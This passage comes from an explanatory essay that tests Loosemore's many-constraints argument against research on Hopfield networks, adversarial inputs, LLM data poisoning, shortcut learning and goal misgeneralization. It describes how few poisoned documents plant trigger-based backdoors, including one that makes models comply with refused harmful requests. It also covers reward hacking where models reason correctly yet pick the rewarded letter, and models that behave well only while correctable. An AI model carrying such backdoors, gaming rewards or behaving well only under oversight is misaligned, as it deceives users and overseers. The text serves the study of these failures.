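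That ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows as a system uses more inputs. In the next table, each input is +1 or −1, and a positive total means the right answer. In every row the total is ten times the typical shift from random changes of size 1, so all three systems resist noise equally well.

| Inputs | Share supporting the right answer | Total | Aligned change per input that cancels it |
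|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 50.5% | 10,000 | 0.01 |

The last row is closest to what Loosemore wanted, since no single input or small group of inputs matters. It is also the easiest to overturn, because deliberately changing every input by just over 1% reverses the answer. Random changes would have to be about ten times as large as the inputs to do the same.

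More constraints don't always make the network easier to push into the wrong state. If 55% of the inputs support the right answer, however many inputs there are, the aligned change needed stays at 0.1. But then the extra inputs protect only against noise. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a similar explanation in 2014, suggesting that neural networks are easy to fool because they are too linear. Loosemore's gas is safe from such an attack because nobody can control its molecules one by one.

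A settling network is more complicated than a single sum. An attacker can change its starting state, add an input that tilts the energy landscape while the network settles, or change the weights, which reshapes the landscape.

### Moving the starting state

The hospital machine from earlier stores three acceptable plans in 100 units, and it can recover each plan after any 16 units are reversed. Suppose it starts in the plan that gives both sedatives and checks on the patient overnight. If an attacker reverses 18 of the 25 units that represent the overnight check, the network settles into the dangerous mixture of both drugs and no check. If 30 randomly chosen units are reversed instead, it almost always returns to the safe plan.

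The same arithmetic applies to larger networks that store only a few patterns. Random reversals have to affect nearly half the units before the network loses a pattern, but an attacker needs to reverse just over a sixth, all chosen from units where two other patterns match each other and differ from the target. If the energy uses cubes of the overlaps instead of squares, the attacker has to reverse about a fifth.

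This advantage is much smaller than a hundredfold, and it doesn't grow with the network. Each unit is either on or off, so an attacker can't change all of them slightly.

Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, calculated how much interference of this sort a network of limited size can withstand. The guarantees assume that once the state is close enough to the target pattern, its overlap with every other pattern stays below a fixed limit. They also assume that the combined interference at each unit is weaker than the target's pull.

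In the experiments, a network began with an overlap of 0.6 with the target. Before each of ten rounds of updates, an adversary reversed a fixed share of the units that were currently correct. A cautious estimate of the share the network can tolerate is

½ (γ − (n−1)β)

where γ is the starting overlap, β is the largest overlap between stored patterns and n is the power in the energy. With cubes, 500 units and 1,250 stored patterns, β was 0.224 and the estimate came to 7.6%. A formula based on how overlaps scale in large networks gave 28.5%. In practice, recall failed about half the time at 16%, so the large-network formula badly overstated the network's resistance.

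Gaikwad also compared an adversary that reversed the most weakly held units with one that chose more loosely among vulnerable units. In every configuration, both adversaries reached the 50% failure point at the same share of reversed units. This suggests the number of reversals mattered more than the choice of units. But neither adversary steered the network towards a particular rival pattern, whereas the attack on the hospital machine does.

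### Tilting the landscape

An outside input that stays on while the network settles, unlike a changed starting state, adds a slope to the whole landscape, which can move or remove the valleys.

In a large network that stores a single pattern using Hebb's rule with a factor of 1/N, a net input of 1 holds each unit in place. An opposing input has to exceed 1 to flip a unit. Crosstalk from other stored patterns reduces this margin.

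To see how quickly the margin shrinks, suppose every unit receives an input of size b against the stored pattern. In the last section's equation for the capacity limit, erf(y)/y then becomes (erf(y) − b)/y. The memory survives opposing inputs up to the largest b for which the equation still has a solution. A similar calculation covers inputs of the same size with random signs.

| Load (patterns per unit) | Largest input survived, all against the pattern | Largest input survived, random signs |
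|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 0.138 | 0 | 0 |

A memory near its capacity can therefore seem stable even though a small, deliberate change would push it into the wrong state. But even at a load of 0.10, a deliberately chosen input must still be about half as large as a random one to do this, because each input directly affects only one unit, and that unit has its own margin.

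A coordinated input has the same hundredfold advantage over a random one when the network has to choose between interpretations. At low load, all stored patterns have almost the same energy. In a network of 10,000 units, an input of 0.01 per unit toward one pattern lowers that pattern's energy by 100, while the same input with random signs would change it by about 1. A network that has already settled on another pattern will stay there, because 0.01 is far below its margin. But slow annealing will lead the network to the pattern the attacker chose, much as it could lead the hospital machine to its dangerous plan.

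*Input-Driven Dynamics for Robust Memory Retrieval in Hopfield Networks* (Betteti, Bullo and colleagues, 2024) points out that textbook accounts treat a cue as the network's starting state but rarely explain how an outside input sets that state. If the input stays on and blends several memories, it can distort the energy landscape until none of those memories corresponds to a minimum. In the paper's simulations of this case, the classical network ended in a mixed state.

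Betteti and colleagues instead use the input to set the strength of each stored memory. A memory exists as a resting state only if the input matches it well enough. If no memory does, the network goes to a neutral state they call confusion. For a machine reading an instruction, that would be much better than settling on a wrong reading. This design wouldn't stop an attacker who knows which memory to strengthen, though, because the input now determines which memories are available.

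### Changing the weights

Storing one more pattern by Hebb's rule changes each weight by 1/N, up or down, where N is the number of units. In a network of 10,000 units that already stores 500 random patterns, this change is 0.0001, or about 4.5% of the size of a typical weight (√500/10,000, or about 0.0022). Yet the new pattern becomes an attractor as stable as any of the other 500.

If each weight changed by 0.0001 (e) at random, the net input to a unit would shift by about 0.01 (100e). The changes that store a pattern all push a unit's input in the same direction when the network is in that pattern, so they again add up to 10,000e, which is 1. At this load, about two thirds of the usual change, or roughly 3% of a typical weight, is enough to create an attractor.

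An attacker can add a new pattern to the network by supplying an example for it to store. Adding the pattern requires coordinated changes to about 50 million connections, but the learning rule makes these changes whenever it stores an example. As with any stored pattern, the new one cannot be identified from any single weight.

Extra patterns can also damage existing memories. In one of Gaikwad's experiments, a network of 500 units that used cubes recalled 2,500 random patterns perfectly when started with 20% of its units wrong. Recall fell to zero with a second set, in which a third of the patterns had about a quarter of their entries copied from one pattern. With 500 patterns, the same kind of copying reduced recall only to 98%.

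### Speckles that pass for digits

In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, Krotov and Hopfield (2017) tested how the power in the energy function affects a network's resistance to deliberate changes to its input. They used digit-recognizing networks like those in their 2016 paper, with powers of 2, 3, 20 and 30. All four had similar error rates on ordinary test images, between 1.4% and 1.8%, which did not indicate how well each would resist deliberate changes.

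One experiment began with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to make a network more certain that it was seeing a particular digit. For networks with powers of 2 and 3, this produced speckled images that no person would recognize as digits. The network with a power of 2 was 98.5% confident in its own speckled images on average, and the network with a power of 3 also accepted them. The networks with powers of 20 and 30 gave them a confidence of about 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten digits. The same procedure run on those two networks produced plausible handwritten digits.

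They also started from 10,000 real test images and changed each one until the network's second choice just overtook its first. At low powers, the altered digit looked like the original with a little speckle. At a power of 30, it looked like two digits merged, or one digit with another faintly visible behind it. The network with a power of 30 still correctly classified 97% of the images that fooled the low-power networks. The low-power networks often misread the images made with a power of 30, but those images looked ambiguous.

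An attacker who lacks access to a model may still be able to fool it with an attack developed on another. Krotov and Hopfield note that adversarial images often fool models with different designs and even different training data. They take this as a sign that the models represent the world in similar ways. If separate minds converge on the same concepts, as Loosemore expected, an attack developed on one is more likely to work on the others.

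The experiment tested only a simple task, and the paper's claims about what people would see are based on sample images, not on measurements of how observers classified them. Images designed for the network with a power of 30 could still fool it, but only through changes that a person could see and understand.

This result is a difficulty for Loosemore's argument. The networks that pool many memories were vulnerable to the speckles, while those that resisted them had a single point of failure. Krotov and Hopfield suggest a possible compromise, in which a high-power network screens inputs for a more accurate but more vulnerable one.

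### Why prototypes resist

*Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting* (Thériault and Tantari, 2024) explains the difference mathematically. A "teacher" network has one hidden pattern and produces noisy examples of it. A "student" network must infer the pattern from the examples, which act as its memories. In the vulnerable case, each example barely resembles the pattern, but a great many together reveal it.

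The attacker takes a state that matches the hidden pattern and replaces a share ε of its entries with those of one example. That example now pulls on the state with a strength proportional to ε^(n−1), where n is the student's power. The other examples jointly pull towards the pattern with a strength proportional to A(1−ε)^(n−1), where A grows with the number of examples and with how informative they are. The student recovers as long as

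ε < A^(1/(n−1)) / (A^(1/(n−1)) + 1)

With n = 4, the attacker has to replace half the entries when A = 1, but only about 9% when A = 0.001. Random noise of the same size is far less effective because random values don't noticeably pull the network toward any example. Simulations with 1,024 units agreed well with the formula.

The formula supports one part of Loosemore's intuition. All the examples together support the right answer, the attack uses only one, and adding examples makes the network harder to fool. Thériault and Tantari suggest this is one reason larger neural networks are often more robust.

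In the resistant case, each example already resembles the hidden pattern, so an attacker who moves the state to one of the examples only replaces one correct answer with another. But the teacher has a single pattern, so the model can't represent an attack that changes one meaning into another. Thériault and Tantari acknowledge that modeling such an attack would require a teacher with at least two patterns.

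A recent comparison shows that high capacity doesn't guarantee resistance in practice. *Robust Auto-associative Memory via Convolutional Restricted Hopfield Networks* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2026) tested how well three kinds of memory network retrieve stored photographs from altered copies. The three were a modern Hopfield network, which has an exponential energy; a predictive coding network, which settles by reducing the errors in its own predictions; and the paper's own design, which compresses an image before settling.

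When Lin and colleagues tested networks with 100 stored images, the mean squared error across eight attacks ranged from 0.0005 to 0.021 for their own network, from 0.06 to 0.17 for the modern Hopfield network, and from 0.08 to 0.16 for predictive coding. They built the attacks on a separate model because direct attacks on networks that settle are unstable. An attack designed for their network might therefore do more damage. The changes were also large, at up to 30% of the full brightness range.

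### Image classifiers in 2026

Researchers have tried for more than a decade to make deep networks resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs. The most widely studied defense is adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 image classifiers trained this way between 2018 and 2024. The table gives averages for three of its four tests.

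| Test and largest change per pixel | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Defended models, unaltered images | Defended models under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3% | 99.5% | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 3% | 96.1% | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, 1.6% | 91.0% | 73.1% | 46.7% |

On CIFAR-10, a set of images in just ten categories, such as cats and trucks, the most robust model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly but only 75.3% under attack. Models defended against such attacks are also, on average, 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than undefended models with the same architecture.

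Even a network that resists these attacks may not group things as people do, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) states. Resistance to small changes keeps a network's answer steady near its training examples, but it doesn't ensure that the network draws a concept's boundary in the right place, which Loosemore's argument requires in strange cases.

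### A few hundred documents

Attackers can also change a network's weights by tampering with its training data, which is called data poisoning. They often aim to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Because language models learn from enormous collections of text, one might expect a handful of bad documents to have little effect.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Some of the training documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred such documents were not enough, but 250 were, at every model size. For the largest models, those 250 made up 0.00016% of the training text. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as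 the smallest ones, but this gave them no extra protection.

The group found the same pattern when it fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. The backdoor in these tests made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. More training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. In one set-up in *PoisonForge* (2026), ten poisoned fine-tuning examples produced the planted behaviour 58% of the time, averaged over 12 models.

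Having many constraints doesn't help in a situation that none of them covers, which may be why the clean text doesn't counteract the poison. When a network stores an extra pattern, the other 500 patterns barely overlap with it, so they hardly oppose it. Likewise, ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so nothing in them counts against the planted response.

Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of itself that had been told to answer in German. A user called Michael had requested all the lists, and they contained no German. With only these lists as training data, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned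 Michael, and never on the control prompts.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't separate Michael from the task of continuing number lists, so the model links the hidden trait mainly to the task and doesn't show it in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task weaken that link, which leaves Michael as the best explanation for the trait. Clarke and colleagues saw a similar effect with examples of cheating on graded tasks, where adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% under the prompt used with the cheating examples. In a small digit classifier, adding clean data raised the rate of planted errors from 9.8% to 60.5%.

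This undermines a natural defense of Loosemore's position, that many good examples will dilute any harmful influence. It also means an inspector could test the suspicious examples in isolation, find no effect and wrongly pass them as safe. But the effect needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, no matter how much clean data accompanies them.

Studies disagree on whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their percentage. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, it depended on the percentage, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Findings on model size also conflict. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models and found the larger ones more susceptible. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that size made little difference at first, but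 after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, larger models kept less of the poison's effect. The largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, kept under 15% of it, compared with about 40% for the smallest.

Most of these planted behaviours are narrow, and gibberish is not a catastrophic misreading. But they matter for Loosemore's argument because they show that a tiny part of a machine's training can create a firm response that its ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal. This can happen without an attacker, since *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* includes careless selection of training data among its threats.

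### When the search is the attacker

Krotov and Hopfield's speckled images came from searching only for whatever the network would score most highly as a given digit. A machine that searches for the plan it scores most highly as "making people happy" runs the same kind of search on its own concept of happiness. If that concept has errors, a thorough search will tend to find them, even if no one is trying to attack the machine.

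Suppose a machine describes each plan by 10,000 aspects, each of which is either +1 or −1. Its score for a plan is the plan's true value plus a mistake of either +0.01 or −0.01 for each aspect. For a typical plan the mistakes mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 1. If the machine draws a million plans at random, the most overrated one will have an error of nearly 5. If it can adjust every aspect separately, it can make every mistake positive, for a total error of 100. It would then rank that plan above an accurately scored one whose true value is 50 higher.

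The damage therefore depends on how the machine searches as well as on how accurately it scores plans. The same scoring system could be adequate for choosing among a dozen plans suggested by people but dangerous for designing new ones. Testing it on ordinary plans would show errors of about 1 and would not reveal the error of 100.

Real plans are less flexible than this, because their aspects depend on one another. A machine might also detect that a plan is unlike anything it has learned, as the high-power networks did with the speckles. Loosemore could also answer that he was arguing against exactly this arrangement, which pairs a powerful search with a separate, fixed score. In a swarm relaxation system, the knowledge used to judge a plan also shapes it from the start.

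But relaxation is also a search for low energy. The search is mild, and if it starts from a sensible plan, it usually ends near one. This is less likely if the system uses noise or repeated attempts to find a lower-energy state, as a machine meant to outthink people presumably would.

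## Do trained networks learn the intended goal or a shortcut?

The overrated plans in the last section came from small mistakes in a machine's score for happiness. In a modern network, such mistakes come from training, which adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the examples. The mistakes can be large, because a network can match every example by following a rule its designers didn't intend.

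Researchers had long studied this failure under other names, such as dataset bias, before *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gave a unified account of it. The paper sorts the rules a network might learn by the tests they pass. Some rules fit the training examples but fail on new examples of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut also works on new examples of the same kind but fails when conditions change, while the intended rule still works.

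In their simplest demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A person would use shape, but location works just as well on these pictures, and so does counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network used location, so its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects around.

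They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from how common it was there. Similarly, rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in color were actually smelling the paint.

A network that has learned a shortcut passes any number of tests, provided they resemble its training data. This weakens the argument that a machine that badly misread its goal would have failed its tests long before it became powerful. Geirhos and colleagues add that much larger datasets don't solve the shortcut problem, because cows stand on grass in most photographs, however many one collects.

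### Color against shape

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a test in which each rule's accuracy can be calculated exactly. The network must sort handwritten digits into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. The researchers deliberately mislabeled 25% of the images, so a network that classifies by shape can match the labels at most 75% of the time.

They then colored each digit red or green. The color matched the label for 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other, but for only 10% of the test images. A network that uses only color therefore scores 85% on average in training and 10% on the test.

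| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: go by color | 85% | 10% |
| Rule: go by shape | 75% | 75% |
| Network with standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Same training, images in gray | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Network with invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |

The network with standard training did far worse than a coin toss on the test. It scored 87.4% in training, slightly more than any rule about color and shape could achieve, so it must also have memorized some individual images.

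Combining the two clues doesn't help here. When color and shape disagree, color is right more often in training, so the best policy is to follow color every time. Splitting shape into many weak constraints, one for each stroke and curve, wouldn't help either. On a mislabeled image, these constraints are all wrong together, so they count as a single constraint that is right 75% of the time.

The researchers' method, invariant risk minimization, looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in both training sets. Color doesn't qualify, because it matches the label 80% of the time in one set and 90% in the other. But the method works only if someone has kept the two sets apart. If color had been equally reliable in both, nothing in the data would have shown that it was the shortcut.

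### Why the easy feature wins

Color was the better predictor in that training data, so training rewards a network for relying on it. Networks also rely on simple features when complex ones predict the label equally well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex features had no effect because the networks did not use them. This held across several architectures.

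Researchers call this preference simplicity bias. The early demonstrations used partly artificial data, where features are easy to define. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defined the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

One cause of shortcut learning is gradient starvation. Training changes the weights in proportion to an error signal. With the usual method for classifiers, this signal is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the right answer. If there are two possible answers and the network's score for the right one is z, that probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The signal is 0.5 at a score of 0 but only 0.007 at a score of 5. Once an easy feature has pushed the score up to 5, the signal is too small for the network to learn much else from that example.

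A small linear network shows how this affects many weak constraints. The network has 51 features, all of which point to the right answer in every training example. One feature has a signal strength of 10, and the other fifty each have a signal strength of 1. All weights start at zero.

1. At each step, a feature's weight grows in proportion to its strength, so the strong feature's weight grows ten times as fast as the others.
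2. A feature adds its weight times its strength to the score. The strong feature therefore adds a hundred times as much as any weak one, and twice as much as all fifty together.
3. When the score reaches 5 and learning almost stops, the strong feature supplies 3.33 of it and the fifty weak ones supply 1.67. Without the strong feature, the weak ones would have gone on learning until they supplied all 5.
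4. If the strong feature then points the wrong way, the score is 1.67 − 3.33, or about −1.67. The network gives the wrong answer a probability of 84%, although fifty of its 51 features point to the right one.

Kish also had a formula for samples in which some members count more than others, which divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares. If each feature's weight is its share of the score, these 51 features are equivalent to about 2.2 equally weighted ones. A network with billions of parameters could likewise base a decision on very few effective constraints, and counting its parameters wouldn't reveal this.

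Loosemore could point out that 101 weak features would have outweighed the strong one. In this network, it takes more than k² weak features to outweigh one that is k times as strong as each of them. So his machine needs either very many constraints or a guarantee that none is much easier to learn than the others.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines the effect more generally. Feature A starves feature B if making A stronger lowers the trained network's response to B. The paper proves that this happens when a stronger and a weaker feature partly overlap in the training examples, for tasks with two possible answers and networks wide enough to behave almost linearly.

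As a remedy, the paper also proposes penalizing the network for producing extreme scores, so that the error signal lasts long enough for weaker features to develop. On the colored digits, this raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% without separating the two training sets. However, the researchers used the test images to tune both this method and the methods they compared it with.

The repaired network still responded to color. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the color, both it and the standard network were right 9.4% of the time. But the standard network had complete confidence in its wrong answers and the repaired one had less, so shape could override color when the digits were present. This is good evidence for Loosemore's general idea, because the network with more working constraints did resist a misleading one. However, ordinary training hadn't produced such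 a network.

A standard network trained to classify hair color in photographs of celebrities was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% of the time for blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training images. Adding the penalty raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2% but lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%.

Starvation can also be useful, because ignoring the other features protects the network from overfitting if the easy feature stays reliable. *Gradient Starvation* borrows a thought experiment about a network trained on a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. The network can get a perfect score on the book by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. Following the arrows is harmless in itself, but once the network has learned to do it, training no longer pushes it to learn chess.

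### An agent that runs past the coin

A shortcut makes a classifier give wrong answers, but it may make an agent competently pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent scores badly in a new environment but still acts capably, as if pursuing a different reward from the one it was trained on.

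Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns a reward. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

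An agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident, so the raw success rate is misleading. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference probably comes from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

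The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than just going right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates next to the wall, whether or not a coin was there. Two parts of one agent had learned different goals from the same rewards, and neither goal was the coin. This is some evidence against Loosemore's expectation that separate minds will drift towards the same concepts.

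The agent pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over only the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to produce an agent that found coins anywhere. But the variety an agent needs depends on the task. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent still used location as a guide until that region was quite large.

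Another experiment rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a training method that concentrates on situations where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These would include rare levels where the intended goal and the shortcut lead to different actions. The paper's checks confirm that the low-scoring agents were still competently pursuing the wrong goal.

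Loosemore has a reasonable objection to all of these games as evidence. His argument is about a machine with a lot of knowledge that conflicts with the bad plan, whereas the CoinRun agent knows only what the game taught it about coins. Language models do have that kind of knowledge.

### Knowing the answer and choosing A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a rough equivalent of CoinRun for language models. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and rewarded models for choosing the right answer. In one version of the training, the right answer was always option A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the right answer in random positions.

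Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 67% after ordinary training. After the biased training, it chose A 99% of the time and scored 26%. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters fell from 82% to 31%.

The models had often worked out the right answer. They wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and another model judged whether it supported the correct solution. The next table gives the share of test questions on which a Qwen2.5 model reasoned correctly and then chose a wrong option.

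| Parameters | Ordinary training | Right answer always A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 22% | 17% |
| 1.5 billion | 11% | 43% |
| 3 billion | 6% | 66% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 10% |
| 14 billion | 3% | 5% |

A stricter check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, gave only 19% for the model with 3 billion parameters. The size of the effect therefore depends on the measure, but the pattern is clear enough. In one case, a model's reasoning explicitly ruled out option A, but its final answer was A.

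These models had the relevant knowledge and had even applied it to the question, but it didn't affect their choice because the reward had strengthened a direct route to A. That is closer to reading a goal correctly without acting on it than to misreading it. Loosemore would say that in his design the same constraints govern thought and action, so the two could not separate. The experiment shows that thought and action can start out connected in a system and become disconnected during training.

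The shortcut also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose A 77% of the time, up from 27%. This resembles the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. On a single moral question, the model chose a harmful option 84% of the time when that option was A and never when it was B. After 200 more training steps with the answers in random positions, two of the three copies of this model still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects.

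The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly resisted the shortcut, perhaps because they could already solve the problems easily, which made the intended solution nearly as easy to reward. This gives some support to the view that more capable systems will have fewer such failures. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't determine which models are susceptible. Their first stage of training rewarded a bare letter with no reasoning, which may have favored the shortcut from the start. They also tested no models larger than 14 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

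Work on shortcuts that nobody planted is harder to interpret because nobody controls the training data. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found language models relying on links between a sentence's grammatical form and its subject area. The paper treats its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative because those models' training data isn't known, and it didn't test models that reason step by step. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that misleading associations in training text lead to consistent, highly confident errors that persist in larger models.

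*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 patterns that mislead models when they answer questions about images. It tested 15 models built for this task, and even the best frequently relied on such patterns. Further training on artificial examples also helped the models with patterns that the training had not included. So a model can learn to look at more of the scene in general, without separate training for each shortcut. The training lowered overall performance, which suggests that some of the models' ordinary success had depended on shortcuts.

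### Does good teaching settle the matter?

Kaj Sotala and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel drew opposite conclusions in 2015 from the same conversations with Loosemore. Sotala proposed the Degrees of Freedom Thesis, which holds that human values leave so much room for interpretation that a machine could learn them, display them in every test, and still, after becoming superhuman, extend them in a way most people would reject.

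Goertzel's Value Learning Thesis, from an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, is nearly the reverse. He argues that a machine will very likely end up with human values if people teach it those values with reasonable consistency and thoroughness, by interacting with it as its intelligence rises to the human level, and if it has little computing power to spare. His main reason is that human values form a complicated web, which is easier for a machine with limited resources to have than to fake, just as it is easier to be honest than to keep track of many lies. A journal version, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, describes the thesis as only "semi-formalized".

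The experiments support Sotala's basic point, since the location of the stars, the color of the digits and the right-hand end of the level all fit the training as well as the intended rule did, or better. Goertzel's argument considers only two possibilities, that a system has the values or that it fakes them. The CoinRun agent was a third case, because it wasn't faking but pursued a simpler goal than the one its designers wanted. A shortage of computing power would presumably favor such a simple substitute.

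In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies and prove that training gradually removes every policy that earns less than the maximum reward. When several policies earn the maximum, whichever starts out more common becomes more common relative to the others.

The advantage can grow quickly. Suppose a shortcut starts with 20% of the mixture and the intended policy with 10%. Both earn a reward of 1, and the other policies, which make up the remaining 70%, earn nothing. Solving their equations for this case shows that by the time those other policies shrink to 1% of the mixture, the shortcut has gone from twice to about fourteen times as common as the intended policy. Since both earn the same reward, training only amplifies the shortcut's initial lead, which could come from simplicity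 bias, for example.

Barzdukas and colleagues also built such a model deliberately. They taught a small language model to answer either as "Alice", who solved questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, or as "Bob", who did the opposite. Rewarding correct answers on A questions raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and reduced accuracy on B questions from 40% to zero, although the questions differed only in their labels. In another version, with questions labeled by year, training on 2025 questions left the model underperforming on those from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 questions didn't help with 2027. The researchers don't expect natural failures to look much like this. Their model shows only that a model can succeed in training and fail elsewhere in this way.

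Sotala had similarly suggested that many people may behave well mainly because others hold them to account, and that power then reveals what they value. The same problem arises in training a machine. People can correct the machine throughout training, so "behave well" and "behave well while people can correct you" would earn the same rewards. Sotala also describes a person with strong psychopathic traits who was socially successful, even charismatic, but believed until quite late in life that other people cried as a deliberate social tactic.

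However, the experiments support Goertzel's emphasis on thorough teaching. A few randomly placed coins were enough to change what an agent pursued, and ordinary human life contains many situations in which a crude substitute for human values gives the wrong answer. One commenter on Sotala's post made the related point that a machine that learns from dealing with people can't see their dopamine levels, so the drip's rule, "maximize dopamine", is more complicated for it to learn than "do what people say they want". Simplicity bias would help people in that case, but it would harm them if the machine learned an even simpler rule, such as making people look pleased.

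So what a network learns depends on whether its training includes cases that separate the intended goal from simpler alternatives. It's obvious which cases to add when the goal is a coin and the alternative is a wall, but with human values, the designers would first have to think of the alternatives.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to have an agent identify the possible goals itself. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward, and produced two candidate goals that fitted its earlier training: reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. When a person picked the correct goal from a pair of images, the agent trained on that goal and got the coin in 71.7% of levels. When nobody picked and it pursued both goals at once, it still got the coin in 65.4%. The algorithm belongs to a company that some of the researchers work for, and they showed results for only this one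 game. The agent could also offer this choice only because it had already seen levels where the two goals led to different places, and because it could explore them without risking disaster.

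## Can anyone tell that the system has settled wrongly?

The agent in that last experiment did best when a person could compare its two candidate goals and pick one. A system that often settles wrongly could still be safe if something reliably revealed the mistake before the system acted on it. The warning could come from the network's own state or from the people its plan affects.

### Reading the margins

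The energy of a Hopfield network is the sum of contributions from every unit, and the separate contributions are more informative than the total. A unit's margin is its state multiplied by its net input, and its contribution to the energy is minus half its margin. If the margin is positive, the input holds the unit in its current state, and a larger margin means a firmer hold.

In each of the hospital machine's three safe plans, all 100 units have a margin of 97. In the dangerous blend, which combines both sedatives with no overnight check, 25 units have a margin of 147 and the other 75 have a margin of 47. An inspector who could read the margins could tell the blend from the safe plans without knowing what any unit stands for.

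In 2004 Robins and McCallum used this kind of unevenness as the basis for a test called the stability ratio, which compares the most weakly held tenth of the units with the most firmly held tenth. In networks of about 32 units, they could use it to separate stored patterns from spurious states, but the cutoff differed between networks. For the hospital machine, the ratio is 1 in a safe plan and 0.32 in the blend.

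McAlister and colleagues wanted a test that would carry over to new networks. They sorted each state's unit energies from lowest to highest and trained simple classifiers to recognize the kind of state from that list alone. The training data came from ten networks, and the test data came from others that the classifiers had never seen. These were the heavily loaded networks with 20 prototypes described earlier. A typical test gave these results:

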